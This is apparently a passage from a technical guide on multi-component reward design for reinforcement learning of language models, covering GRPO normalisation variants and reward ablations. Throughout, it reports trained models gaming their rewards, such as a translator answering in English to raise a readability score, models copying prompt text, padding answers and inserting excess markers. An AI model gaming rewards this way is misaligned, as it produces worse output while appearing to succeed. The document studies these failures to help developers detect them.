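| D | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.94 | −1.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.374 | |

The update makes A and C more probable, although both score lower than B and D on BERTScore and the principle reward. Passing the length test earns a full point, while the best and worst outputs differ by only 0.4 on the principle reward, 0.10 on ROUGE and 0.03 on BERTScore. B would come first only if the weight on length were below 0.30.

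BERTScore has the least influence of the four components, despite having the highest average. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a component's average level cancels out and only the differences between outputs count. BERTScore gives most text a score within a narrow range, so its differences are tiny. The rescaling its developers recommend would multiply them by about six, but they would still be far smaller than those from the length test.

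The spreads also suggest the order in which the rewards are exploited. Once every output passes the length test, the length reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects the advantage. The sum then ranks the outputs B, D, A, C, as the principle reward does, because that component has the next largest spread. ROUGE and BERTScore would have little effect on the ranking until the principle scores stopped varying too.

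The alternative is to normalise each component before adding. For each column, the program subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation (figures rounded):

| Output | ROUGE | BERTScore | Length | Principle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.14 | −0.45 | +1.00 | −0.63 | +0.06 |
| B | −0.41 | +1.34 | −1.00 | +1.26 | +1.19 |
| C | +1.51 | −1.34 | +1.00 | −1.26 | −0.10 |
| D | −1.24 | +0.45 | −1.00 | +0.63 | −1.16 |

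B is now clearly on top, and C has fallen just below average.

### Spread and correlation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each component. For a very large group of outputs, their first theorem gives the correlation between component i and the advantage as

corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢ · σ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component, σis the standard deviation of the sum, and Xᵢ is the total of the component's covariances with all the others. If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For example, two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. A weight multiplies the component's standard deviation, so doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation.

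In the four-output example, the correlations are 0.99 for length, 0.83 for ROUGE, −0.83 for BERTScore and −0.90 for the principle reward. ROUGE varies very little, but the two outputs that pass the length test also happen to have the highest ROUGE, so the update reinforces ROUGE along with length. It pushes BERTScore and the principle reward down because their correlations are negative, even though their weights are positive.

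MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each component and adds the results with equal weights. Their second theorem gives the new correlation as

corr(rᵢ, A) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

Zᵢ is the sum of component i's correlations with the other components, Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ, and K is the number of components. The formula no longer includes the spreads. If the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K, or 0.5 for four components.

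The components in the example are strongly correlated, and their actual values are 0.24 for ROUGE, 0.36 for BERTScore, −0.02 for length and 0.26 for the principle reward. Length previously had almost total control and now has none. BERTScore and the principle reward have a correlation of 0.99, and both give higher scores to the outputs that fail the length test, so together they outweigh it. Adding a component that nearly duplicates another has much the same effect as doubling its weight, and normalising does not prevent that.

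Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured this effect in a model learning to call software tools. With rewards normalised over the whole batch, the terms due to correlation made up 34% of the variance of the sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that MO-GRPO ranks outputs in the same order whatever units a component uses. Rescaling ROUGE from 0–1 to 0–100 has no effect under MO-GRPO, but under GRPO it would increase ROUGE's influence and could reverse the ranking.

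### The translator that stopped writing Japanese

The theorems predict that GRPO will favour the component with the larger spread. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards. BLEURT is a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability scores how easy Japanese text is to read. On the test texts, jReadability's standard deviation was roughly two to three and a half times BLEURT's.

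Three models with about 3 billion parameters each were trained. GPT-4o-mini then compared their translations with the starting model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
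| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT in all three models. The change was most extreme in Llama, which began to answer in English instead of Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, it returned a simpler English sentence about the past ten years. This output scored 0.99 on jReadability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Its BLEURT score was 0.57, only 0.12 lower than that of the MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation, which scored 0.40 on jReadability. The English sentence therefore had the higher total reward, 1.56 compared with 1.09.

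Sampling more outputs made the problem worse. As the group size for Sarashina increased from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while the MO-GRPO scores hardly changed. The effect was weaker in two larger models. Under GRPO, the BLEURT score fell by only 0.02 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and did not fall for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

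The win rates come from comparisons made by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, with no human judges. Qwen's translations won 88.8% of comparisons under MO-GRPO, which is puzzling because its scores on the two rewards barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's choices must have depended on some quality that neither reward measured.

### Patching the flawed score

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment for Chinese, replacing jReadability with a readability score called TRank. TRank's standard deviation was more than ten times BLEURT's on most kinds of text, and the GRPO-trained Llama stopped writing Chinese in about two thirds of cases. They then patched the score by heavily penalising any output that a language-detection program did not recognise as Chinese. The table compares the Llama results before and after the patch. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation.

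| Training | Non-Chinese outputs, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% → 1.2% | 33.2% → 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% → 1.2% | 28.3% → 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% → 0.6% | 71.7% → 74.0% |

The patch closed nearly the whole gap between the methods without balancing the two rewards. It probably widened the spread of TRank's scores, since the penalty was far outside their usual range. A dominant component evidently does little harm if the policy can't exploit it. But a developer can only patch a flaw after noticing it, whereas normalising gave most of the protection in advance.

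When the components conflict, balancing them can mean that training achieves very little. In a further test on general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a score for staying close to the reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, Qwen finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. They consider this the right outcome for two opposed rewards, but they had no held-out measure to show which model wrote better answers.

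### Different rewards, identical advantages

In January 2026, a team at NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method by a different argument. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward component within the group, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the results. It then normalises these sums again across the whole training batch, so that the updates don't grow with the number of components. Without this last step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

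They argue that GRPO loses information about how far apart the outputs' total rewards are. Suppose two outputs can each earn two yes-or-no rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of (−0.71, +0.71), because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. So when the other output earns nothing, an output that earns both rewards is reinforced no more than one that earns a single reward. Before the batch step, GDPO gives advantages of (−0.71, +0.71) for totals of (0, 1) and (−1.41, +1.41) for (0, 2).

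*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains a model to caption images, proves that GRPO also loses information with continuous rewards. If one output's scores change but their weighted total doesn't, all the advantages stay the same.

GDPO does not separate every such case. Suppose the first two of three outputs earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. With equal weights, the normalised scores cancel and all three advantages are zero, as under GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues mistakenly give this as a case that GDPO resolves. *GD²PO* (2026) addresses such cancellation by discarding outputs on which the components strongly conflict.

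*GPDPO* (2026) measures this disagreement as the share of outputs with a positive advantage on one component and a negative advantage on another. In the four-output example, that share is 100%, so a strict filter would leave no outputs to learn from.

It is also debatable whether giving equal advantages to outputs with equal totals is a fault. If the designer means one point of ROUGE to be worth one point of the principle reward, two outputs with the same total are equally good by definition.

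In the first experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy with 76.3% of outputs in the right format, while GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% in the right format. Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps some of the distinctions that GRPO loses, but it gave 29.3% accuracy and no outputs in the right format.

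### Easy rewards and conditions

Normalising did not stop the policy from pursuing the easiest reward first. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GDPO and GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it started to decline again after about 400 steps.

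In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

One explanation is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, they get the same correctness reward and only the length reward varies. The advantage is then w·(r − mean(r)) divided by w·std(r), where r is the length reward and w is its weight, so w cancels. Length alone therefore determines the advantage on such problems at any positive weight.

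Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore changed the reward itself, so that the policy earns the easy reward only if it also does well enough on the hard one:

conditioned reward = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

For mathematics, an answer had to be both short and correct to earn the length reward. The table shows the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
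|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods left the model less accurate than before training. Only GDPO with the condition improved accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong answers. The condition also made the weights work as intended, so lowering the length weight in steps from 1 to 0.25 steadily relaxed the limit. On the other four benchmarks, adding the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by less than two points, with small gains on two of them.

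In the four-output example, suppose an output must score at least 0.7 on the principle reward to earn its length point. A and C then lose that point, and even the raw sum ranks the outputs B, D, A, C. But the principle score comes from a judge that a policy may fool, whereas a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct. A summary that fools the judge would also earn the length point, so the condition increases the reward for fooling the judge.

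Making one reward conditional on another also correlates them. In their tool-calling experiments, Olaleye and colleagues set every secondary reward to zero unless the call earned some credit for accuracy, and found that this condition was the main source of the correlations between rewards.

### Equal influence and correct influence

Normalising makes each component's spread count equally, whether or not its differences mean anything. In the four-output example, a gap of 0.03 on BERTScore counts slightly more than a gap of 0.4 on the principle reward. Suppose BERTScore had given B 0.87 and C 0.90, the reverse of their scores in the table. The order under the raw sum would stay the same, but with normalisation C would rise from third to first, with a sum of +2.59, and B would fall from first to last. BERTScore makes mistakes of this size. In Li, Chang and colleagues' television example, it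 scored the worse answer 0.02 higher.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect weights each component by w/σ on each prompt, so a score that hardly varies gets a very large weight. Their length reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among outputs that earned it. When all four outputs to a prompt had the right format, the format reward contributed nothing, and GDPO scaled up the small differences in length reward until they counted as much as large ones would. For a single reward, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt grows in proportion to 1/σ².

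Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this sensitivity in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and corrupted the length reward by setting it to zero for an arbitrary share of outputs. Without corruption, training raised correctness by about 10 to 12 percentage points. With the reward corrupted for 10% of outputs, no method lost more than 0.4 points, but at 30% GDPO lost 5.9 points, about half its gain.

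A group of four short answers shows why this could happen. If three get a length reward of 1 and the fourth gets an arbitrary 0, the fourth answer's normalised length score is −1.73. A wrong answer among three correct ones would get the same score for correctness. The experiment has one run per setting and did not include ordinary GRPO, so it does not show whether the raw sum would have worked better.

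Wang, Chen and colleagues propose to reduce a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum:

adjusted weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average score as a fraction of the available range, and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With γ = 0.75, a length reward that averages 0.97 keeps about 7% of its weight. At 30% corruption, this method lost between 2.1 and 2.7 points. It also led to longer answers, because it reduces the pressure to keep them short.

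### The opposite rule

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, regard a large spread as a sign of useful signal and a small one as likely noise. They normalise each component and then weight it by its standard deviation:

A = Σ wₖσₖAₖ / Σ wₖσₖ

Multiplying by σₖ undoes the normalisation, so the outputs keep their raw-sum order and only the size of the update changes. In the four-output example, A and C would still rank highest, but their advantages would be about half as large as under GRPO because the reward components conflict.

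*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weighted total unnormalised and changes only its divisor, which it calculates from the correlations between components. Under either method, the length test would still decide the winner.

A standard deviation alone can't distinguish real differences in quality from errors in the score, and the evidence on whether spread indicates useful signal is mixed. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, a policy chose among 50 options using three rewards, and the reward with the largest spread was mostly random noise. The policy found good options faster with per-component normalisation than with GRPO. In the corruption test, DVAO lost 10.2 points, nearly all it had gained from training, probably because arbitrary zeros widened the spread of the length reward and so increased its weight.

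Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for correlation by *whitening* the rewards, which means transforming them to be uncorrelated before adding them up. This can turn a positive weight negative. For two rewards with weights a > b > 0, the second weight becomes negative when the rewards' correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run, the rewards for correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and the whitened weights were 2.94 and −2.01. The policy learned to avoid the requested format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging such near-duplicates. Merging would also suit BERTScore and the principle reward if they always agreed as closely as they did in the four-output example.

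### How normalising compares with the raw sum

Several teams have compared GDPO with GRPO on the raw weighted sum. Accuracy measures differ between studies, so figures are comparable only within a row. The table gives the average where a study used several models, unless it states a model size.

| Study | Task | Raw sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Tool calling, two models | 34.7% | 36.8% |
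| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Mathematics, three models | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calling, two models | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4B model | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 8B model | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, four models | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | 47.9% | 47.4% |
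| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, three rewards | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, four rewards | 51.9% | 51.6% |

GDPO usually gained a point or two, or made no real difference. Its largest gain, in the three-reward experiment, came where accuracy varied widely between GRPO runs, so greater stability may explain much of that gain.

In the two mathematics failures, GDPO left the models much worse than before training, when they scored 25.8% and 33.3%, although nearly all their answers met the length limit. Jiang and colleagues also tested per-component normalisation without GDPO's final batch step. Those runs reached 38.8% and 45.4%, almost the same as the raw sum, so normalising each component cannot be the whole cause of the failures. The batch step may have made the GDPO runs unstable, although Liu, Dong and colleagues had added it to prevent instability.

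None of these tasks involves ROUGE or BERTScore, and most have a correct answer that a program can check. The translation experiments are closer to summarisation, and normalising helped much more there, at least until the patch removed the flaw.

The choice also depends on what the designer means by a weight. If it sets how many points on one score are worth a point on another, Olaleye and colleagues note that adding the raw rewards before normalising, as GRPO does, preserves that ratio. If it is meant as a share of influence, the components need comparable spreads first, and designers can then give less weight to scores they trust less. Some methods learn the weights during training as Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for breaking a limit.

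Rewards can be given comparable spreads without recalculating their scales for every group. Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed throughout training. This version showed no reward hacking either and did almost as well as MO-GRPO, so they concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. With fixed scales, small differences between outputs with nearly identical BERTScores would stay small. But the scales have to suit the texts. In their test data, jReadability averaged about 0.7 on social media posts and between 0.4 and 0.5 on news, and they warn that such differences could make training with fixed values unstable.

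## Reward ablations: retraining on subsets of the components

In a *reward ablation*, developers retrain the policy with some reward components removed and compare the results. They do this to find out whether the policy produces good text, because the formulas for spread and correlation predict only which component will dominate an update.

### Three designs

With four components, a developer can train on each one alone, on all but one at a time, or on every non-empty subset. The first two designs each take four runs, plus one for the full mixture. The third takes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 runs: four single components, six pairs, four sets of three and the full mixture.

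Training on one component shows what that score encourages when no other component constrains the policy. Leaving one component out is closer to the decision developers usually face, which is whether to keep it. Only training on every subset shows how the components affect one another.

Retraining on every subset of a reward's components usually takes too much compute. *ReFIne* (2025) trains reasoning models on four terms weighted 0.25 each, and one GRPO run took about two days. At that rate, training on all 15 non-empty subsets with three random seeds each would take 90 days if the runs were done one after another. *ReFIne* limits its ablation to its smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The reward in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* has 34 components, which form about 17 billion subsets. It groups these components into nine targets, which still form 511 non-empty subsets.

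### What has to stay the same

The runs need the same starting model, prompts, group size and number of steps. The weights are harder to keep comparable. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty, which is that the ideal policy for a reward R is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as halving β, so a policy trained with a larger total weight moves further from its starting point, whatever the components measure.

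The Harwick summaries show how much this can matter. Suppose the starting model writes the paraphrase 80% of the time and the keyword string and the padded summary 10% each, and β is 0.1. The ROUGE-1 scores are 0.54, 0.79 and 0.36, and the length bonuses are 0.17, 0.13 and 0.52. The formula then gives these probabilities (rounded):

| Reward | Paraphrase | Keyword string | Padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
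| None (starting model) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| ROUGE-1, weight 1 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| Length bonus, weight 1 | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Both, weight 0.5 each | 61% | 22% | 18% |
| Both, weight 1 each | 37% | 38% | 25% |

ROUGE and the length bonus each favour a different kind of bad text when used alone. At half weight, these biases partly cancel out, but at full weight the mixture looks slightly worse than ROUGE alone. A developer who added the length bonus without reducing the weight on ROUGE would wrongly conclude that the bonus did not help.

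In its ablations, *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) removed reward components and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) left the remaining weights unchanged, so their total fell with each removal. Under standard GRPO, both methods give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. The advantages differ if the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing them, or uses an algorithm that keeps the scale.

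Developers also need to check the KL budget, which limits how far each policy may move from the starting model. Policies trained for the same number of steps can move different distances, because some rewards are easier to learn. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises and then falls with distance, so a comparison at one step may measure one policy before its peak and another after it. Recording the KL distance at every checkpoint lets developers also compare policies at similar distances.

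Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds produce different policies. Hamidieh and colleagues trained some of their policies twice and compared other differences with the difference between the repeated runs.

Their main result could make the full grid cheaper. According to the formula above, the ideal policy for a weighted sum is a product of the policies trained on the single rewards:

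π_mix(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ∏ (π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^w_k

Four single-component runs could therefore be used to predict the other 11 subsets without further training. In tests that combined up to 16 rewards, mostly on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the prediction recovered most of the reward gained by actual training. Its error was often about as large as the difference between two training runs. But the formula is exact only for ideal policies and whole outputs, and Hamidieh and colleagues have to apply it one token at a time. The formula could help a developer decide which subsets to train, but it can't replace training on the chosen mixture.

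### How to read the results

The most informative table shows each trained model's score on every reward component, including those left out of its training, and on a held-out measure. Here is an invented example for the Harwick summariser, with human ratings from 1 to 7. Bold marks the score that each single-component run was trained on.

| Trained on | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Length | Principle | Human rating |
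|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| ROUGE only | **0.65** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| BERTScore only | 0.43 | **0.88** | 0.71 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Length only | 0.41 | 0.88 | **1.00** | 0.58 | 4.7 |
| Principle only | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.15 | **0.93** | 3.9 |
| All but length | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 4.2 |
| All four | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 5.4 |

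The main sign of exploitation is that a component's score rises sharply when the policy trains on it alone, while the held-out measure falls. Both ROUGE and the principle reward show this pattern here. The model trained on the principle reward also has a very low length score, so it probably exploits the reward by writing far too much.

BERTScore did not rise even when it was the only reward. The policy failed to learn from it, so this run doesn't show whether BERTScore can be exploited. Zhao and colleagues' preference training on BERTScore had a similar outcome.

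Removing the length component from the full mixture lowers the human rating from 5.4 to 4.2, even though the length score reached its maximum with almost no effect on the rating. A developer without human ratings would miss this, because the other three scores have a higher total without the length component (2.24) than with it (2.16).

A fall in one of the other components is weaker evidence of harm. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) used several rewards to train a 1-billion-parameter model to reason about scientific papers. Removing either the attribution reward or the format reward improved every score on the ARIES data set but lowered ROUGE-L and BERTScore on the QASA data set. Neither metric can show conclusively whether the answers got worse.

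Even a held-out measure may cover only part of the task. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) removed five components, one at a time, from the reward for a tool-using model. Without the reward for well-formed arguments in tool calls, the model scored higher on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and 4.2 points lower on another. A developer who had run only the first benchmark would have dropped a useful component.

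### Single rewards that led to copying

*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* gives a clear example of exploitation. Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan trained a model to play a patient with a substance use disorder so new counsellors could practise. Each prompt contains the patient's history, a counsellor's question and a short description of one feature of the patient's thinking, such as a core belief. The model's answer should express that feature in natural speech.

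Two of the rewards measure attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. One favours attention to the described feature and the other to the question. The third depends on length and is −1 for up to 30 words, 0 at 40 and 1 from 130 up. In the full mixture, attention had a weight of 0.9 and length 0.1.

The next table shows how many words the answers shared with the prompt, measured by ROUGE-1. A high score here suggests copying.

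| Rewards in training | Overlap with feature | Overlap with question | Answers under 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to feature | 0.532 | 0.028 | 98.4% |
| Attention to question | 0.023 | 0.647 | 94.7% |
| Length | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0% |
| All three | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0% |

The researchers read the outputs of the first two models and found that many copied the description or the question exactly or nearly so. Copying a passage is an easy way to increase attention to it. ROUGE was not part of the reward, so it could serve as a held-out check.

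It is less clear what stopped the copying. The model trained on length alone has nearly the same overlap scores as the model trained on the full mixture. An answer of 40 words can't consist of one short copied phrase, so the length reward may have prevented most of the copying despite its small weight. A run with both attention rewards and no length reward would have tested this, but the table includes no models trained on two rewards. The table also doesn't report how well the single-reward models expressed the patient's thinking, so it can't show what the attention rewards contributed beyond the effect of the length reward.

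### Adding one component at a time

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) built up their reward mixture in stages. TRACE scores the structure of a chain of reasoning. A classifier labels each sentence, for instance as a claim, evidence or a self-check. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to how well the labels match a list of sound sentence types, and 0.3 to whether good transitions between sentences outnumber bad ones.

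In preliminary runs, each added component removed one exploit:

- With TRACE alone, the reasoning shrank to a single claim followed by very little evidence.
- With a length reward added, the reasoning was long and well structured but factually irrelevant.
- With a reward for correct answers as well, both problems eased.

The TRACE formula explains the first collapse, because both of its parts are averages and so do not penalise short chains. If the classifier labels them correctly, one claim and one piece of evidence earn full marks for sentence types and at least half marks for transitions, for a total of at least 0.85. By comparison, seven established models averaged between 0.59 and 0.75 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The length reward was (2/π)·arctan(0.2·n) for n sentences, which gives 0.24 for two sentences and 0.92 for 40. That was enough to make long reasoning worthwhile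 again, but neither score measured whether the reasoning was true.

In the main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 74.8% on GSM8K. Training on accuracy and length raised this to 77.9%, and adding TRACE raised it to 84.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, the corresponding scores were 55.8%, 57.9% and 59.9%. These results support the full mixture. The evidence for the exploits is weaker, because Kim and Yang describe them only in words. They also do not report a run with TRACE and accuracy but no length reward, so it is unclear whether the length reward still mattered once accuracy was included. The main runs also had no KL penalty, and leaving it out can make exploits easier.

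Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give numbers for a similar sequence in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to replace unnecessary steps with a skip marker. A correct answer earned 2 points, and a high ratio of markers to steps earned up to 1 more. The model lost a point if it used too many markers and another if its response was too long.

| Rewards in training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
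|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5% | 296 | 88.2% | 3,704 |
| Correctness and skip ratio | 75.9% | 557 | 51.0% | 4,083 |
| The same, with a limit on markers | 78.7% | 458 | 85.0% | 2,694 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 79.2% | 168 | 85.0% | 2,439 |

A policy can raise the skip ratio by leaving out real steps or by inserting extra markers. Ten written steps and 40 markers give a ratio of 80%, even if the model has skipped nothing. This partial mix cut accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, by 37 points. It also made the responses longer, although the skip reward was meant to shorten them. Li, Zhong and colleagues blame the excess markers, and the recovery after they limited the number of markers supports this explanation.

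The original model had not gone through the supervised training that introduced the markers, which may account for some of the difference between the first two rows. That training can't explain most of the drop, because the models in the last two rows also went through it. The length penalty was added last, so these runs don't show whether it would have prevented the excess markers without the separate limit.

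*ATLAS* (2026) found a similar exploit by removing components from a full mixture. The model answers questions about images and is partly rewarded for using special tokens meant to support its reasoning. When the developers removed the penalty for overusing these tokens, the model produced up to 18.7 of them per output, and its accuracy on the BLINK benchmark fell from 51.3% to 47.0%. Removing the length penalty made outputs 43.8% longer without improving accuracy.

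### Partial mixes of the four scores

No published study seems to have applied these designs to the exact mixture of ROUGE, BERTScore, a length score and a principle reward, so evidence on it has to come from studies of two scores at a time.

In an early experiment on news summaries, Li, Lei and colleagues trained with ROUGE-L alone, BERTScore alone, and both together, which covers every non-empty subset of the two components. The mixture produced more repetition than BERTScore alone. A larger total weight can't explain this, because the two components were weighted 0.5 each, which kept the total at 1.

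In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) tested a similar pair with GRPO. Their 8-billion-parameter model answers questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam and explains each answer. The main reward compares the explanation with a tutor's. Unlike BERTScore, it represents each text as a single vector, or embedding, and measures how similar the two vectors are. Three other rewards check whether the answer is correct, the format is right and a reasoning section is included. Language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

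| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554.4 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| Language-model judge | 1480.6 |
| None (baseline model) | 1466.8 |

Pappone and colleagues conclude that mixing in word overlap is counterproductive for this task, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a 12-point difference. On the usual Elo scale, 12 points means winning about 52% of comparisons. The 47-point gap between embedding similarity and ROUGE-L corresponds to about 57%, so the evidence that ROUGE is a poor replacement for embedding similarity is stronger than the evidence that adding it is harmful.

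The design also makes the small gap hard to interpret. The total reward was an unweighted sum, so adding ROUGE reduced the share of every other component, including correctness. A fairer test would have split the original weight between ROUGE and embedding similarity.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) adds a length penalty to a rubric reward. The model's reasoning and answers had grown much longer during reinforcement learning, and its developers suspected reward hacking. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the whole reward at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy on CL-bench fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, so at least some of the extra reasoning had been useful. In *Sphinx*, by contrast, longer reviews covered no more of the checklist. A length component therefore needs its own ablation on each task.

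Chang and colleagues came closest to testing an overlap score with a learned reward. They averaged BLEU and a reward model, which did no better in training than BLEU alone. None of these studies trained on three of the four scores together. It remains untested, for instance, whether BERTScore still adds anything once the mixture includes a principle reward.

### Testing on the trained scores

Many ablations evaluate the trained models with the same formulas that supplied the reward. An early example is *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for including the expected facts, supporting its sentences with citations and avoiding irrelevant citations. They ran the ablation without reinforcement learning, by sampling several continuations of each sentence, keeping the sequences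 with the highest rewards, and fine-tuning the model on the best complete answer.

The results below come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, where each answer is a list.

| Rewards in training | ASQA: expected facts included | ASQA: sentences with support | QAMPARI: expected items included | QAMPARI: listed items that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 17.5% | 20.7% |
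| Correctness only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

On ASQA, training on the correctness reward alone raised the score for facts by one point and lowered the score for citations by 28. Each model did best on what its own reward measured, which would happen whether or not the answers became more useful to a reader.

The last column is more informative, because the correctness reward counted the expected items in an answer but deducted nothing for wrong ones. Training on that reward alone raised the share of expected items included and lowered the share of listed items that were correct. Answers also grew from 11.2 tokens to 15.3. The model had apparently learned to list more items, which made it more likely that some would count.

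A separate judge reduces this circularity, but may share the training judge's blind spots. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained with rubrics for medical consultations gave worse answers after training, as measured by criteria written by physicians. Its scores fell less with a judge from the training judge's model family than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of criteria on which the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half after. The policy seems to have moved towards text that this family of judges overrates.

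*SAGA* (2026) trains models for Nordic languages with a reward based on whether a parser can analyse a sentence's grammar and on how varied the text is. To detect reward hacking, it compares the reward with the result from another parser, Stanza, and flags any gap above 0.20. It also flags large drops in variety and frequent repetition.

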